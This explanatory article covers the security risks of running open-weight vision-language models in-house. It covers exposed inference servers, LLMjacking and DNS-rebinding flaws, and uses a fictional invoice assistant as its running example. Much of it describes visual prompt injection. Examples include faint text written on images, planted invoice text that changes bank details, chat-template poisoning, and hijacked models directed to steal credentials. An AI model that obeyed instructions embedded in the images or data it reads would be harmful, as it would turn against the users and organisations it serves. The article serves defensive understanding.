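# Security risks of running open-weight vision-language models on internal networks

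## What does an organisation take on when it runs a vision-language model itself?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can, for example, describe a photograph or extract the figures from a scanned form. Most people use VLMs as hosted services, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These run on their providers' servers, and users reach them through an app or an API, an interface that other programs can call. The developer of an open-weight VLM publishes its weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Licences vary, and many developers do not release their training data.

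An organisation that runs a vision-language model on its own machines or in its own cloud account is the model's operator. The operator keeps its documents in-house, but it also takes on work that a hosted provider does largely out of the customer's sight, such as filtering inputs and outputs, watching for misuse and patching the server.

A company that buys from several hundred suppliers might set up an assistant on its internal network to handle invoices. A clerk in the accounts department uploads a scanned invoice, and the assistant reads it, looks up the supplier's payment record and updates that record when the clerk asks. The weights, the server and the payment database are all inside the company's network, but the invoices come from outside suppliers, and anyone can send the company a fake one.

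### How LLaVA reads an image

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) has one of the simplest designs of any modern VLM. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, April 2023) introduced it as a combination of two existing models: CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, and Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which kept the basic design and raised the image resolution.

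LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, so the software first fits the invoice to that size. CLIP's vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of vectors, divides the resulting image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. This gives 336 ÷ 14 = 24 patches along each side, or 24 × 24 = 576 in all. The encoder compares the patches with one another and outputs one vector per patch, so each vector carries information about its patch and the surroundings.

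These vectors do not yet fit the language model. *X-LLaVA* (2024), a paper on a bilingual variant, gives the sizes: a patch vector holds 1,024 numbers, while the language model represents each piece of text as a vector of 5,120. A small network, the projector, converts one into the other. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix W:

H_v = W · Z_v, with Z_v = g(X_v)

Here X_v is the image, g the vision encoder, Z_v the patch vectors and H_v the projected vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network in place of W. Its output has the same form, with 576 vectors, called image tokens, that are each the same length as a text vector.

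The clerk's question reaches the language model in fewer steps. A tokenizer splits it into tokens (words or parts of words), and a lookup table converts each token into a vector of 5,120 numbers. The language model then receives the image and text tokens as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. If the question is 20 tokens long, the sequence has 596 positions, not counting any standing instructions from the operator. The image fills about 97% of them, so whoever made it supplied most of the input.

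Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images. They compare this stage to "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM", which is a fair description, since the projector translates images into a form the language model can already process. In the second stage, they trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. The vision encoder stayed as OpenAI had published it.

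Nothing in this design marks the content of an image as data to examine, as opposed to an instruction to follow. Once the projector has done its work, the language model applies the same operations to every position in the sequence. The training format draws no line either. The image and the first question sit together in the user's turn, in random order, so the model learned to treat the pair as one request. The training objective is to raise the probability of the right answer X_a:

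p(X_a | X_v, X_instruct) = ∏ p(x_i | X_v, X_instruct,<i, X_a,<i)

In LLaVA, each answer token x_i depends on the image, the instructions and the answer so far. No term ranks these by authority, and only the answer tokens count towards the training loss. LLaVA has a single channel, whereas a database can accept a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so that the name cannot run as a command whatever it contains.

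The ability to read printed words makes a VLM useful for invoices, but it also makes the problem worse. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues added training data on reading text in images. They also tried a high-resolution version that splits a large picture into tiles, encodes each tile separately and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture for context. Changes like these help a model read small print, including print that a clerk would overlook. A sentence on an invoice can therefore reach the language model with much of its meaning intact, in the same turn as the clerk's question.

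Later models have refined the format. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, for instance, puts special tokens before and after each image to mark where it starts and stops, but these tokens don't specify whose instructions the model should follow. A developer can train a model to disregard commands inside images. This may work well, but it only gives the model a tendency to ignore them, and the operator has to measure how strong that tendency is.

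### Which models operators run in late 2026

LLaVA is more than three years old and now matters mainly as a reference design and a test subject for attack research. It is still easy to run on an ordinary desktop computer. A University of Virginia guide from early 2026 lists the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 as a 4.7-gigabyte download that needs about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory. Attack results on LLaVA show what can go wrong in the design, but they are weaker evidence of how often it goes wrong in a model from 2026.

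New open-weight VLMs appear almost weekly. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported on December 4 that Alibaba had released a model that takes text, images and video, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its language model has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The Hugging Face page of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, lists 57 billion, presumably because it also counts extra embedding tables, and the difference matters when sizing hardware. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a family of VLMs that the Allen Institute for AI had released the day before, with open training data and code as well as open weights. inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-VL* is larger, with 124 billion parameters, 5.5 billion of them active, and has an MIT licence. InternVL, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is another long-running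 family.

Nobody publishes a count of the models companies run on their internal networks, so downloads are the available proxy. In August 2026, the counters on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, showed 9.88 million downloads for Google's gemma-4-31B-it, 5.31 million for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 4.54 million for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, all of which accept images. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct dates from October 2025, and its figure suggests that many operators keep using a model well after its successors arrive. Across models of every type, CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives about 2.045 billion Hugging Face downloads for Qwen during 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Automated systems can download the same file repeatedly, so these numbers indicate little more than popularity. Fortune (2026) reports more than 300,000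 derivatives of Qwen, so a download with "Qwen" in its name may well be a third party's modified version.

Operators may give up some accuracy. Roboflow (2026), a company that sells computer-vision tools, tested 49 VLMs on reading text in images. The hosted Gemini 4 Argon came first with 85.7%, and the best open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, placed 19th. This was a preliminary single run by a vendor, so the exact ranks deserve little weight. Still, for a company that needs invoices read correctly, the gap is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of keeping its data in-house.

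### The software around the model

A file of weights needs other software to load it, give it input and act on its output. In the invoice assistant, a request passes through several programs, most of which any web administrator would recognise.

The clerk uploads the scan and types a question in a web interface, which passes both to an API. The API is often compatible with OpenAI's, so existing programs can connect without changes. Behind it, an inference server, commonly vLLM, SGLang, Ollama or LMDeploy, loads the weights and answers requests. Before the vision encoder can start, an image decoder, usually a general-purpose library, unpacks the JPEG or PNG file into raw pixels. This step matters for security because the decoder processes a file that an outsider made.

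Anyone who can reach a model's unprotected API may be able to administer the service as well as use it. *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 307 API endpoints across 16 platforms for running language models, including endpoints for downloading new models and creating knowledge bases as well as for chat. In the study, 75% of the responsive internet-facing services accepted API requests without authentication.

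The last part of the stack is the tools connected to the model. Several open-weight VLMs now support tool use directly. VentureBeat described Z.ai's GLM-4.6V, which comes in sizes of 106 billion and 9 billion parameters, as a vision model with native tool calling. A model with tool access writes a structured request, for example to fetch a supplier's record, and ordinary application code carries it out using credentials that the operator has given the code, so the model never accesses the payment database directly. A wrong output from the model can redirect a payment if those credentials permit updates, but if they permit only lookups, it leads to a wrong answer on a clerk's screen.

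### Who does what in hosted and self-hosted use

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are refusals that the developer trains into the weights, from system-level safeguards, which are the filters, monitoring and account controls around the model. A downloaded model includes only the model-level safeguards.

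CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of an open-weight text model, shows that a model can be separated from its system-level safeguards. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of several American hosted models with these safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals. For its security tests, it used the public versions, with the safeguards on. Downloaded weights resemble the versions used in the capability tests, since they have no system-level safeguards until the operator adds them.

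| Task | Hosted model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training refusals | Provider | Original developer; anyone who controls the weights can undo this work |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Provider; the customer can add its own filters | Operator, or nobody |
| Watching for abuse | Provider, across all its customers | Operator, on its own traffic only |
| Suspending accounts | Provider for customers, customer for its staff | Operator |
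| Patching the inference server and image decoder | Provider | Operator |
| Seeing images and answers | Customer and, within the contract's terms, provider | Operator and any cloud company whose machines it rents |
| Deciding when the model changes | Provider | Operator |
| Limiting what connected tools can do | Customer | Operator |

CAISI points out that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts. At the invoice company, this applies to the administrators who control the server. A clerk who uses the model only through the web page cannot edit the weights, so any refusals the developer trained in still apply.

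Monitoring is harder to replace. A hosted provider serves many customers, so it can detect an attack on one and protect the rest. The invoice company has only its own logs, which cover attempts against itself and are useful only if somebody reads them. Patching is more ordinary work, but somebody has to be responsible for doing it quickly. In a small firm, the person who installed the assistant as an experiment may be the only one who knows which version of the inference server it runs.

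The bottom row of the table is the same for hosted and self-run models. A hosted provider does not know that this company requires two signatures before a supplier's bank details change, and its filters will not enforce that rule. If the company sent its invoices to a hosted VLM and connected the same tools, it would still have to decide what the assistant may update without a human check.

Confidentiality is a large part of the case for self-hosting. Liu, Hu and colleagues report that organisations choose it for control over data privacy, operational autonomy and customisation. Invoices, for example, reveal prices, bank accounts and business relationships. An organisation that runs its own model can process them without sending them to an outside provider, whose retention policy or data breach could expose them. It still has to protect its own copies, including the images and conversations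 that the web interface stores.

A downloaded model also stays the same until somebody replaces it. The provider of a hosted model can update or retire it on its own schedule, after which earlier test results may no longer apply. An operator can test one exact file, record its checksum and keep using it, but the test has to cover the version in service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed format because Z.ai appeared to serve that format to its own users, and reproduced two of the developer's benchmark results to rule out errors in its setup. It also warned that tests against the developer's API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards, so scores from a vendor's hosted version are a poor substitute for testing the download.

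Access to the weights also lets an operator inspect the model's internals and retrain it. The company could train its assistant further on its own invoice layouts, or on examples of invoices that contain planted instructions. This doesn't require a large laboratory. Liu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 in about a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors, using 1.2 million publicly available examples. Retraining can also weaken the model's original refusals, so the operator has to test it again afterwards.

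### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and server compromise

Three kinds of attack on such a system often go under the same name, although they involve different attackers and call for different defences.

Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in data that a model reads to make it do what an attacker wants instead of what the user asked. It is called visual prompt injection when the instructions are in an image. At the invoice company, the attacker sends an invoice and an innocent clerk uploads it. The clerk asks the assistant to check a total, but text in the scan leads the assistant to request a change of bank details as well. Refusal training offers little protection here because it targets harmful requests. A change of bank details is a routine request, and this one is an attack only because it came from the sender of the invoice.

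In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) defines jailbreaking as an attempt to bypass a model's built-in safety mechanisms. An employee might jailbreak the invoice assistant to get help with a fraud, which the model would normally refuse to give. The harm may fall on people outside the company, and the payment records may stay untouched. An attacker can also use an injected image to carry a jailbreak and get output that the model would otherwise refuse to produce.

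Server compromise exploits a flaw in the software around the model. A malformed image file might trigger a bug in the image decoder that lets an attacker run programs on the machine (remote code execution, or RCE). An attacker might also get the server to send requests to internal addresses that the attacker cannot reach directly (server-side request forgery, or SSRF). The model's behaviour may play no part in either attack, so a server running a well-aligned VLM can still be vulnerable. Patching the server can fix these flaws, but it does not stop the model from following instructions written on an invoice.

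### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases that meet the study's definition of success. These definitions differ enough that the same percentage can mean quite different things in two studies.

Zhu asked a LLaVA model to name the breed of cats and dogs in photographs, offering one right answer and three wrong ones. The untargeted ASR counts every wrong answer, while the targeted ASR counts only the wrong answer the attacker chose. With no attack, the model got 91.0% of the pictures right, so the untargeted ASR starts at 9.0%. For the invoice company, a misread total would count as an untargeted success, while a targeted success would put the attacker's own account number into the payment record. The targeted attack is much more serious, and readers can learn little about it from a study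 that reports only untargeted rates.

CAISI tested a setup closer to the invoice assistant. It ran models as agents in a simulated office, planted attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents, and measured the share of scenarios in which the attack made the model perform a malicious task. For each combination of model, task and document type, it used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best on a separate set of cases. The resulting rate reflects an attacker who has tested attacks beforehand. An average over all 31 attacks would be lower and would understate the risk from such an attacker.

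The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of attack. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 63% when p = 1% and n = 100. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a model that ignores an image once will often ignore the same image again. But an attacker can vary the image, and monthly supplier invoices provide repeated opportunities. CAISI allowed for this with a second test, in which an automated system searched for attacks against each model and recorded how the success rate grew with the number of candidates tried. Attacks that adjust to the model or defence they face are called adaptive. A low ASR against a fixed list of public attacks does not predict how well a model will resist adaptive ones.

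## Does an internal network keep attackers away from the model?

An internal network stops most outsiders from connecting to the model, but an attacker doesn't always need a connection. If a company uses the model to process invoices, an attacker can send an invoice with malicious content in the image. An attacker who wants more control can try to reach the model's API through a server exposed to the internet by mistake, a compromised laptop, an employee's own access, or a web page that makes an employee's browser contact an internal service. A firewall helps against some of these routes, but it doesn't stop the company from passing a malicious invoice to the model.

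### Hostile content in ordinary work

Firewalls control which machines may connect to which. When an attacker emails a fake invoice, the mail server accepts it, and a clerk saves it and uploads it to the assistant. The company permits all of these connections. A malware scanner may check the file for harmful code, but a sentence printed in an image does not contain any.

Staff also paste screenshots into support tickets, scan forms that customers filled in, and save pictures from websites. Any of these can contain text that an outsider wrote. If the assistant searches a shared folder, a file can sit there for months before the assistant retrieves it to answer an unrelated question.

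The sender doesn't need to know much about the target. The same doctored invoice can go to a thousand companies, and the sender loses almost nothing if most of them use no AI. But the sender usually can't see the model's answer or tell which model read the image, and may learn of a success only when money arrives. This makes the attack harder to adjust, although anyone can download a likely model and practise on it.

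### What scans of the public internet found

Direct access is easier to study, because researchers can look for servers that accept requests from anyone. *Silent Brothers*, one of the most detailed surveys, covers the inference server Ollama. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published it in January 2026 with Censys, which scans the internet. By default, Ollama listens only on localhost, so only programs on the same computer can connect to it. Changing one setting makes it listen on every network interface, and its API does not require a password. Anyone can then use the model if the machine is reachable from the internet.

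The researchers scanned for reachable Ollama servers over 293 days and recorded the models and capabilities each listed. They collected 7.23 million observations of 175,108 unique hosts in 130 countries. About 48% of the hosts listed tool calling and 22% listed vision. At least 201 had standard "uncensored" prompts that remove the model's safety guardrails. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could count only prompts visible through the API.

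About 22% of the 175,108 hosts, or 38,500, accept images, but they were not all online at one time. Of all hosts, 36% appeared in only one observation, while 13%, or about 23,000, accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. If vision is equally common in this persistent group, about 5,000 of its hosts accept images.

The tool figure is based on Ollama's capability list, which describes what the model supports. The owner may not have connected any tools to it. SentinelLABS rates tool-enabled hosts without proper authentication as the most severe risk in its data. That rating is reasonable for hosts with tools connected, but the scan can't show how many there are.

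Other counts differ widely. In September 2025, Cisco Talos found 1,139 open Ollama servers using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, ran the same query in April 2026 and found over 25,000, though part of the jump probably came from Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 in a one-day scan on November 10, 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, but the methods differ too much for this to show a decline. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Censys looked at AI tools more broadly and saw their internet exposure grow by more than 60% in nine months.

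None of these scans can measure internal deployments, because a server with a private address does not answer a scanner on the public internet. The scans count exposed servers but not protected ones, so nobody can calculate from them what share of company deployments is exposed. Many of the exposed hosts may not belong to companies. In the SentinelLABS data, 56% of hosts were on fixed-access telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers.

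Still, a server meant for internal use can end up in these counts by accident. Cornelißen describes how this can happen with Docker, a common tool for packaging and running software. Ollama's own Docker example opens the port to other machines as well as to the host. Docker also routes this traffic past ufw, a widely used Linux firewall tool, so an administrator who has blocked the port in ufw may wrongly believe it is closed.

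A customer of the security company Sysdig learned through an attack that it had mistakenly exposed a training system to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sysdig detects AI-assisted malware exploiting Open WebUI misconfigurations* (2025). The system ran Open WebUI, a web interface for self-hosted models, with administrator privileges and no authentication. Attackers used openings like this one to deliver AI-generated malware for Linux and Windows.

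### What attackers do with an open model server

Much of the evidence comes from honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors do. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM, a gateway to other models. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests only checked what was on the server, for example by asking for the model list, and about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. An open server will therefore probably receive visitors within a day.

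Rapid7 also found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 real servers in its data, or 54.8%. Strangers had left entries in the model lists, and some entries from June were still there in November. On 1,817 servers, the list included models loaded from a bare internet address. Such a download shows the owner of that address that the server accepts commands from strangers and can make outbound connections. On 55 servers, the entries contained encoded paths to sensitive files, such as password files. Cornelißen notes that this shows what the attackers wanted but does not prove that they got it. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports that in spring 2026 attackers were also testing whether the download function would send requests to addresses of their choice, a form of SSRF.

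*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a more ambitious use that Sysdig observed first-hand. On June 12, 2026, somebody connected an automated hacking tool to an Ollama server that was open to the internet. For about eight and a half hours, the tool prompted the model to work through each stage of an attack, from identifying a target's software to choosing the next step after a break-in. Two days later, the tool was connected again, with the stages its developer had added during the first session. The attacker didn't need a software flaw because the server had a public address and no password.

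The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could reconstruct it. Every target was on a private network, and the applications were practice ones the attacker had set up. Clark concludes that the tool was still in development and that its purpose is unclear. The case is good evidence that people steal computing power to build attack tools, but it does not show a break-in at another organisation. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes other operators connecting attack tools to exposed AI servers in March 2026.

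*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers' instructions that Symantec captured with a decoy. The instructions directed the model to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The servers the attackers looked for included hastily deployed internal test systems. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so Symantec did not learn how well they would have worked.

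An attacker who hijacks a model server can use it for free, and there is no provider to close the account. Some attackers resell the access. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a supply chain in which one group scans for open AI endpoints, another tests them, and a marketplace resells access at a discount. The owner pays for the hardware and electricity and may notice only that the model has become slow.

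### Attackers inside the network

Suppose the invoice company has avoided all this and its server has only an internal address. The server must still accept connections from the clerks' computers. If the API has no authentication and the network has no internal barriers, every other device on the network can connect too, including guests' devices and compromised laptops. A dishonest employee could bypass the web interface, which requires a login and records conversations, and call the inference server directly. The survey of 307 API endpoints showed that this kind of access can let someone administer the service as well as chat with the model.

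An attacker outside the network can get inside it quickly. On May 10, 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker break into a programming notebook that was reachable from the internet. The attacker found cloud credentials there, used them to obtain a key to an internal gateway, and copied an entire internal database through that gateway in less than two minutes. An AI agent ran the later stages. The attack did not involve an inference server, but one that trusted every machine on the same network would have been an easy next target.

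An attacker can also stay outside and use an employee's browser, which can reach both the internet and the internal network. Browsers normally prevent a web page from reading data from other sites, and they tell sites apart largely by name. In a technique called DNS rebinding, an attacker who owns a domain name first points it at a malicious page and then at an internal address. Because the name has not changed, the browser lets the page communicate with the internal machine. The firewall treats this as an ordinary connection from an employee's computer.

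The most serious known case in AI software is CVE-2025-62593 (CVEs are entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). It affects Ray, a framework for spreading AI training and inference across many machines. Ray accepted jobs without authentication, and a job can run any program. Its developers tried to keep web pages out by rejecting requests labelled as coming from a browser. But Firefox and Safari let a page change that label, as GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) explains. By combining this with DNS rebinding, a malicious page or advertisement could run programs on a developer's own machine or on a Ray server elsewhere in the company's network. Chrome users were safe only because a bug in Chrome, contrary to the web standard, stopped pages from changing the label.

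The advisory rates the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it "Important" instead of "Critical", because someone has to visit the page and the rebinding has to work. The first condition is easily met in a company where people browse the web all day.

Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, and the advisory appeared in November 2025. On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had until August 20 to patch Ray or stop using it. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* notes that private companies have no legal deadline but should treat the flaw as equally urgent. CISA did not publish details of the attacks, so it is unclear how many there were or whether they came through browsers. Even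 an updated server may still accept jobs from any machine that can connect to it, because version 2.52.0 introduced authentication but leaves it off by default.

In a demonstration, Itach and Luz's *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (2026) used the same technique against Ollama when it was set up by NemoClaw, an NVIDIA tool that runs an AI agent in an isolated environment with a local model. To let the agent reach the model, NemoClaw made Ollama listen on every network interface, which disabled Ollama's check against DNS rebinding. The installer still showed Ollama as being on localhost. A single visit to the researchers' web page gave the page control of the API. The page then changed the model's chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model processes, to add the researchers' instruction to every conversation. The change persisted when the conversation was restarted, and the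 model's name and size stayed the same. NVIDIA patched the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, on August 25, 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

### What a hijacked model can reach

An attacker can take over the invoice assistant by putting text in an image, which affects that request, or by changing the template, which affects every clerk until somebody notices. The damage depends on what the application lets the model see and do.

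With no tools, the model can only put text on the clerk's screen. That text can include a wrong total, or a statement that a new account number matches the company's records even though the model was never given those records. Either can cause harm if the clerk believes it. Stealing data is difficult because the answer goes to the clerk, not to whoever sent the invoice. One exception is a web interface that automatically loads images from addresses in the model's answer, since such an address can carry data to an outside server.

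An instruction planted on one invoice can use the application's read access to request payment records. If the application's credentials cover all of the company's several hundred suppliers, the instruction can request all of their records, whereas credentials limited to the supplier named on the invoice expose only that supplier's record. The attacker still needs a way to get the data out, such as a tool that sends emails or opens web pages.

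An attacker who can query the assistant directly also receives its answers directly. SentinelLABS points out that if the assistant can search the relevant documents, harmless-sounding requests are enough to extract information, such as asking for a summary of a project roadmap. Rapid7 found that 28% of the open servers it studied also had embedding models, which software uses to search documents by meaning. It suspects that many of these servers connect to internal files, but did not test this.

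However, access to the inference server does not by itself let an attacker use the assistant's tools. If an attacker asks the server for a supplier's record, the model writes a tool request and the server returns it to the attacker. The company's application never receives the request, so no lookup takes place. Likewise, in Sysdig's June case, the attacker's own software had to carry out whatever the model proposed. To use the company's tools, an attacker has to either get into the application as well or change the model's template and wait for a clerk to ask the assistant something.

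If the assistant has write access, an attacker no longer needs a way to get data out of the network. A planted instruction can make the assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the company then sends the money in its next payment run. If the supplier bills €20,000 a month and complains after two missed payments, the company has lost €40,000 to someone who never connected to its network. The clerk handling the invoice may not notice, because the model can change the bank details and still report the correct total.

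Isolating the model's machine would not have prevented this. Itach and Luz make the same point about the NemoClaw agent. A sandbox protects the computer it runs on, but the damage from a hijacked agent extends to everything the agent has permission to use. At the invoice company, a tool that could mark invoices as paid but not edit bank details would have stopped the attacker from changing the account number.

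## How can text inside an image take over the model's answer?

Visual prompt injection relies on two abilities that users want in a VLM, reading printed words and following written instructions. Training a model never to act on words in an image would make it less useful. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that a robot or a car has to obey a stop sign even if its user never mentioned one. A genuine sign and a planted one both reach the model as pixels, with no record of who put the sign up. Invoices raise a milder form of the same difficulty, because payment terms are instructions printed in an image that the assistant should pass on to the clerk.

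Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, traced a planted command inside Qwen3-VL-8B. Copying the model's internal state at the command's location into other runs made the model carry out the command, though less reliably for images than for typed text. A typed command acted through its own positions in the sequence, but when the command was in an image, the vision encoder had also spread it into vectors for other parts of the page. Deleting only the vectors for the patches that contain the words might therefore leave some of the command's influence.

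### Faint text on 500 pet photographs

Zhu's pet-breed test shows that a small change to an image can take over a model's answer. Zhu had LLaVA-NeXT-72B, a 72-billion-parameter 2024 successor to LLaVA-1.5, choose from four options for each photograph. Zhu took 500 photographs from a public dataset of 37 breeds and resized them to 672 × 672 pixels. On each one, Zhu wrote a short instruction telling the model to give a wrong answer, picked at random from the three wrong options.

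The text had to be faint. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 to 255. Zhu capped the change to any of these numbers at 8, 16 or 32. In the usual notation, with x as the original image and x′ as the altered one, the rule is:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, with ε = 8/255, 16/255 or 32/255

The left side is the largest change to any single colour value. On a grey wall with values of 200, the tightest limit allows letters with values of 192 or 208, a shift of about 3% of the full range. The loosest limit allows 168 or 232. Zhu's software placed the words where the background colour was most even, because faint letters are easiest to make out there.

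| Largest change per colour value | Model gave the attacker's answer | Model gave any wrong answer | Best transfer attack, attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 255 | 37.6% | 41.2% | 7.8% |
| 16 of 255 | 65.4% | 66.6% | 11.8% |
| 32 of 255 | 76.6% | 77.0% | 12.6% |

Without an attack, the model was wrong 9.0% of the time, so it would pick a randomly chosen wrong option in about 3% of cases. The faintest text raised that rate to 37.6%. At the loosest limit, nearly every wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted.

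These are the best results from 15 combinations of font size and number of copies, so an attacker who had to choose one in advance might do slightly worse. More legible text succeeded far more often. With a single copy at the loosest limit, the smallest font succeeded in 8.4% of cases and a font four times as large in 69.4%. Four copies worked better than one, but eight did little or no better than four.

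The last column covers gradient-based attacks, which use a model's weights to calculate small pixel changes. Zhu calculated these changes on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model and transferred them to the larger model, because calculating them there needed too much computing power. The comparison therefore doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by calculating the changes directly on the larger model.

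Zhu's setup also made the attack easier. The user had already listed the attacker's answer as one of four options, so the model could give it without abandoning the task. The model may have taken the text for a caption naming the breed. For a clerk who needs the right total from an invoice, the reason for an error doesn't matter. Someone who forges an invoice also designs the whole page, so no pixel limit applies.

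### Does better instruction-following raise exposure?

Before the main experiment, Zhu tested which models would follow instructions written in a picture. The picture showed a tiger, and the text was an instruction to reply with a greeting instead of a description. Every model could report the text when asked, including PaliGemma with 3 billion parameters and LLaVA versions with 8, 13 and 32 billion. But only LLaVA-NeXT-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 models followed the instruction. A harder instruction, to describe the tiger as if it were a cat, worked only on the GPT-4 models.

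Zhu's explanation is that larger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. If so, upgrading to a more capable model may also make an operator easier to attack. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one picture and most of the models came from different developers, who may have trained them differently.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Devil in the Lens*, using large and small models from the same family. They photographed printed instructions through smart glasses. In one task, the user asked whether the way ahead was safe, and a printed note falsely said there were no stairs. Qwen2.5-VL accepted the false answer in 19.2% of cases with 7 billion parameters and in every case with 72 billion. For Qwen3-VL, the rate was 61.5% with 30 billion parameters and 100% with 235 billion. The rates are multiples of about 3.8 points,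 which suggests only 26 images per task, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. However, the two Qwen2.5-VL models had the same rate in a task about describing events negatively.

A model's small size no longer offers much protection against commands in images. In a document test by Liu, Xu and colleagues, when the command was in a page image, Qwen3-VL-8B replaced its answer with the attacker's phrase in 78% of cases. It has about a ninth as many parameters as LLaVA-NeXT-72B and is far smaller than the 32-billion-parameter LLaVA that ignored Zhu's greeting. The tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but an operator can't assume that an 8-billion-parameter model is too weak to follow such commands.

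Size also predicts little in tests with typed text, where the model doesn't have to read words from an image. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven open-weight models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on assessing notices to pilots. Attacks succeeded between 52.9% and 63.9% of the time, and the rates did not consistently rise or fall with size. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports success rates of 47.0% for Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% for a compressed version with 14 billion. The rate was 27.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, which did about as well on the legitimate task. One explanation that fits all these results is that such attacks work only once a model follows instructions well enough, and that small models now do.

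Beyond that level, training seems to matter more than size. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku followed the printed text in at most 23.0% of cases on any task, while the largest Qwen3-VL followed it every time on three of the six tasks. A public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) drew over 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Resistance there also depended more on model family and training method than on general capability.

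A more capable language model does help with a related error, in which a VLM confuses a word with an object. If somebody sticks a label reading "dog" on a mug, the VLM may call the mug a dog, even though the label contains no command. *SCAM* (2025), a study of such misleading labels, traces the weakness to the vision encoder and finds that larger language models reduce it. Upgrading the language model could therefore make the invoice assistant less likely to misread a stray word but more likely to obey a planted sentence, and testing for one problem would not detect the other.

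### Printed text in a camera's view

The attacker doesn't need to send a file if the organisation takes the pictures itself. A warehouse camera may capture a poster, and a driver's photo of a delivery may include a note taped to the box. The words then have to be legible to the model despite distance, angle and poor focus.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu et al., 2026) tested printed instructions on paper bags, books, posters and screens placed in front of a small vehicle with a camera. A VLM on a server steered the vehicle by choosing from a list of moves. The instructions changed the output in 80% to 98% of cases across six models, with the open-weight Llama 3.2 90B at the bottom of that range.

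The models followed the text less often when it was hard to read. Llama 3.2 90B followed it in 81% of cases at one metre, 50% at three metres and 5% at five metres. When the camera viewed the text at an angle of 60 degrees, no model followed it in more than 31% of cases. Darkness had less effect, and the rates at night ranged from 55% to 97%.

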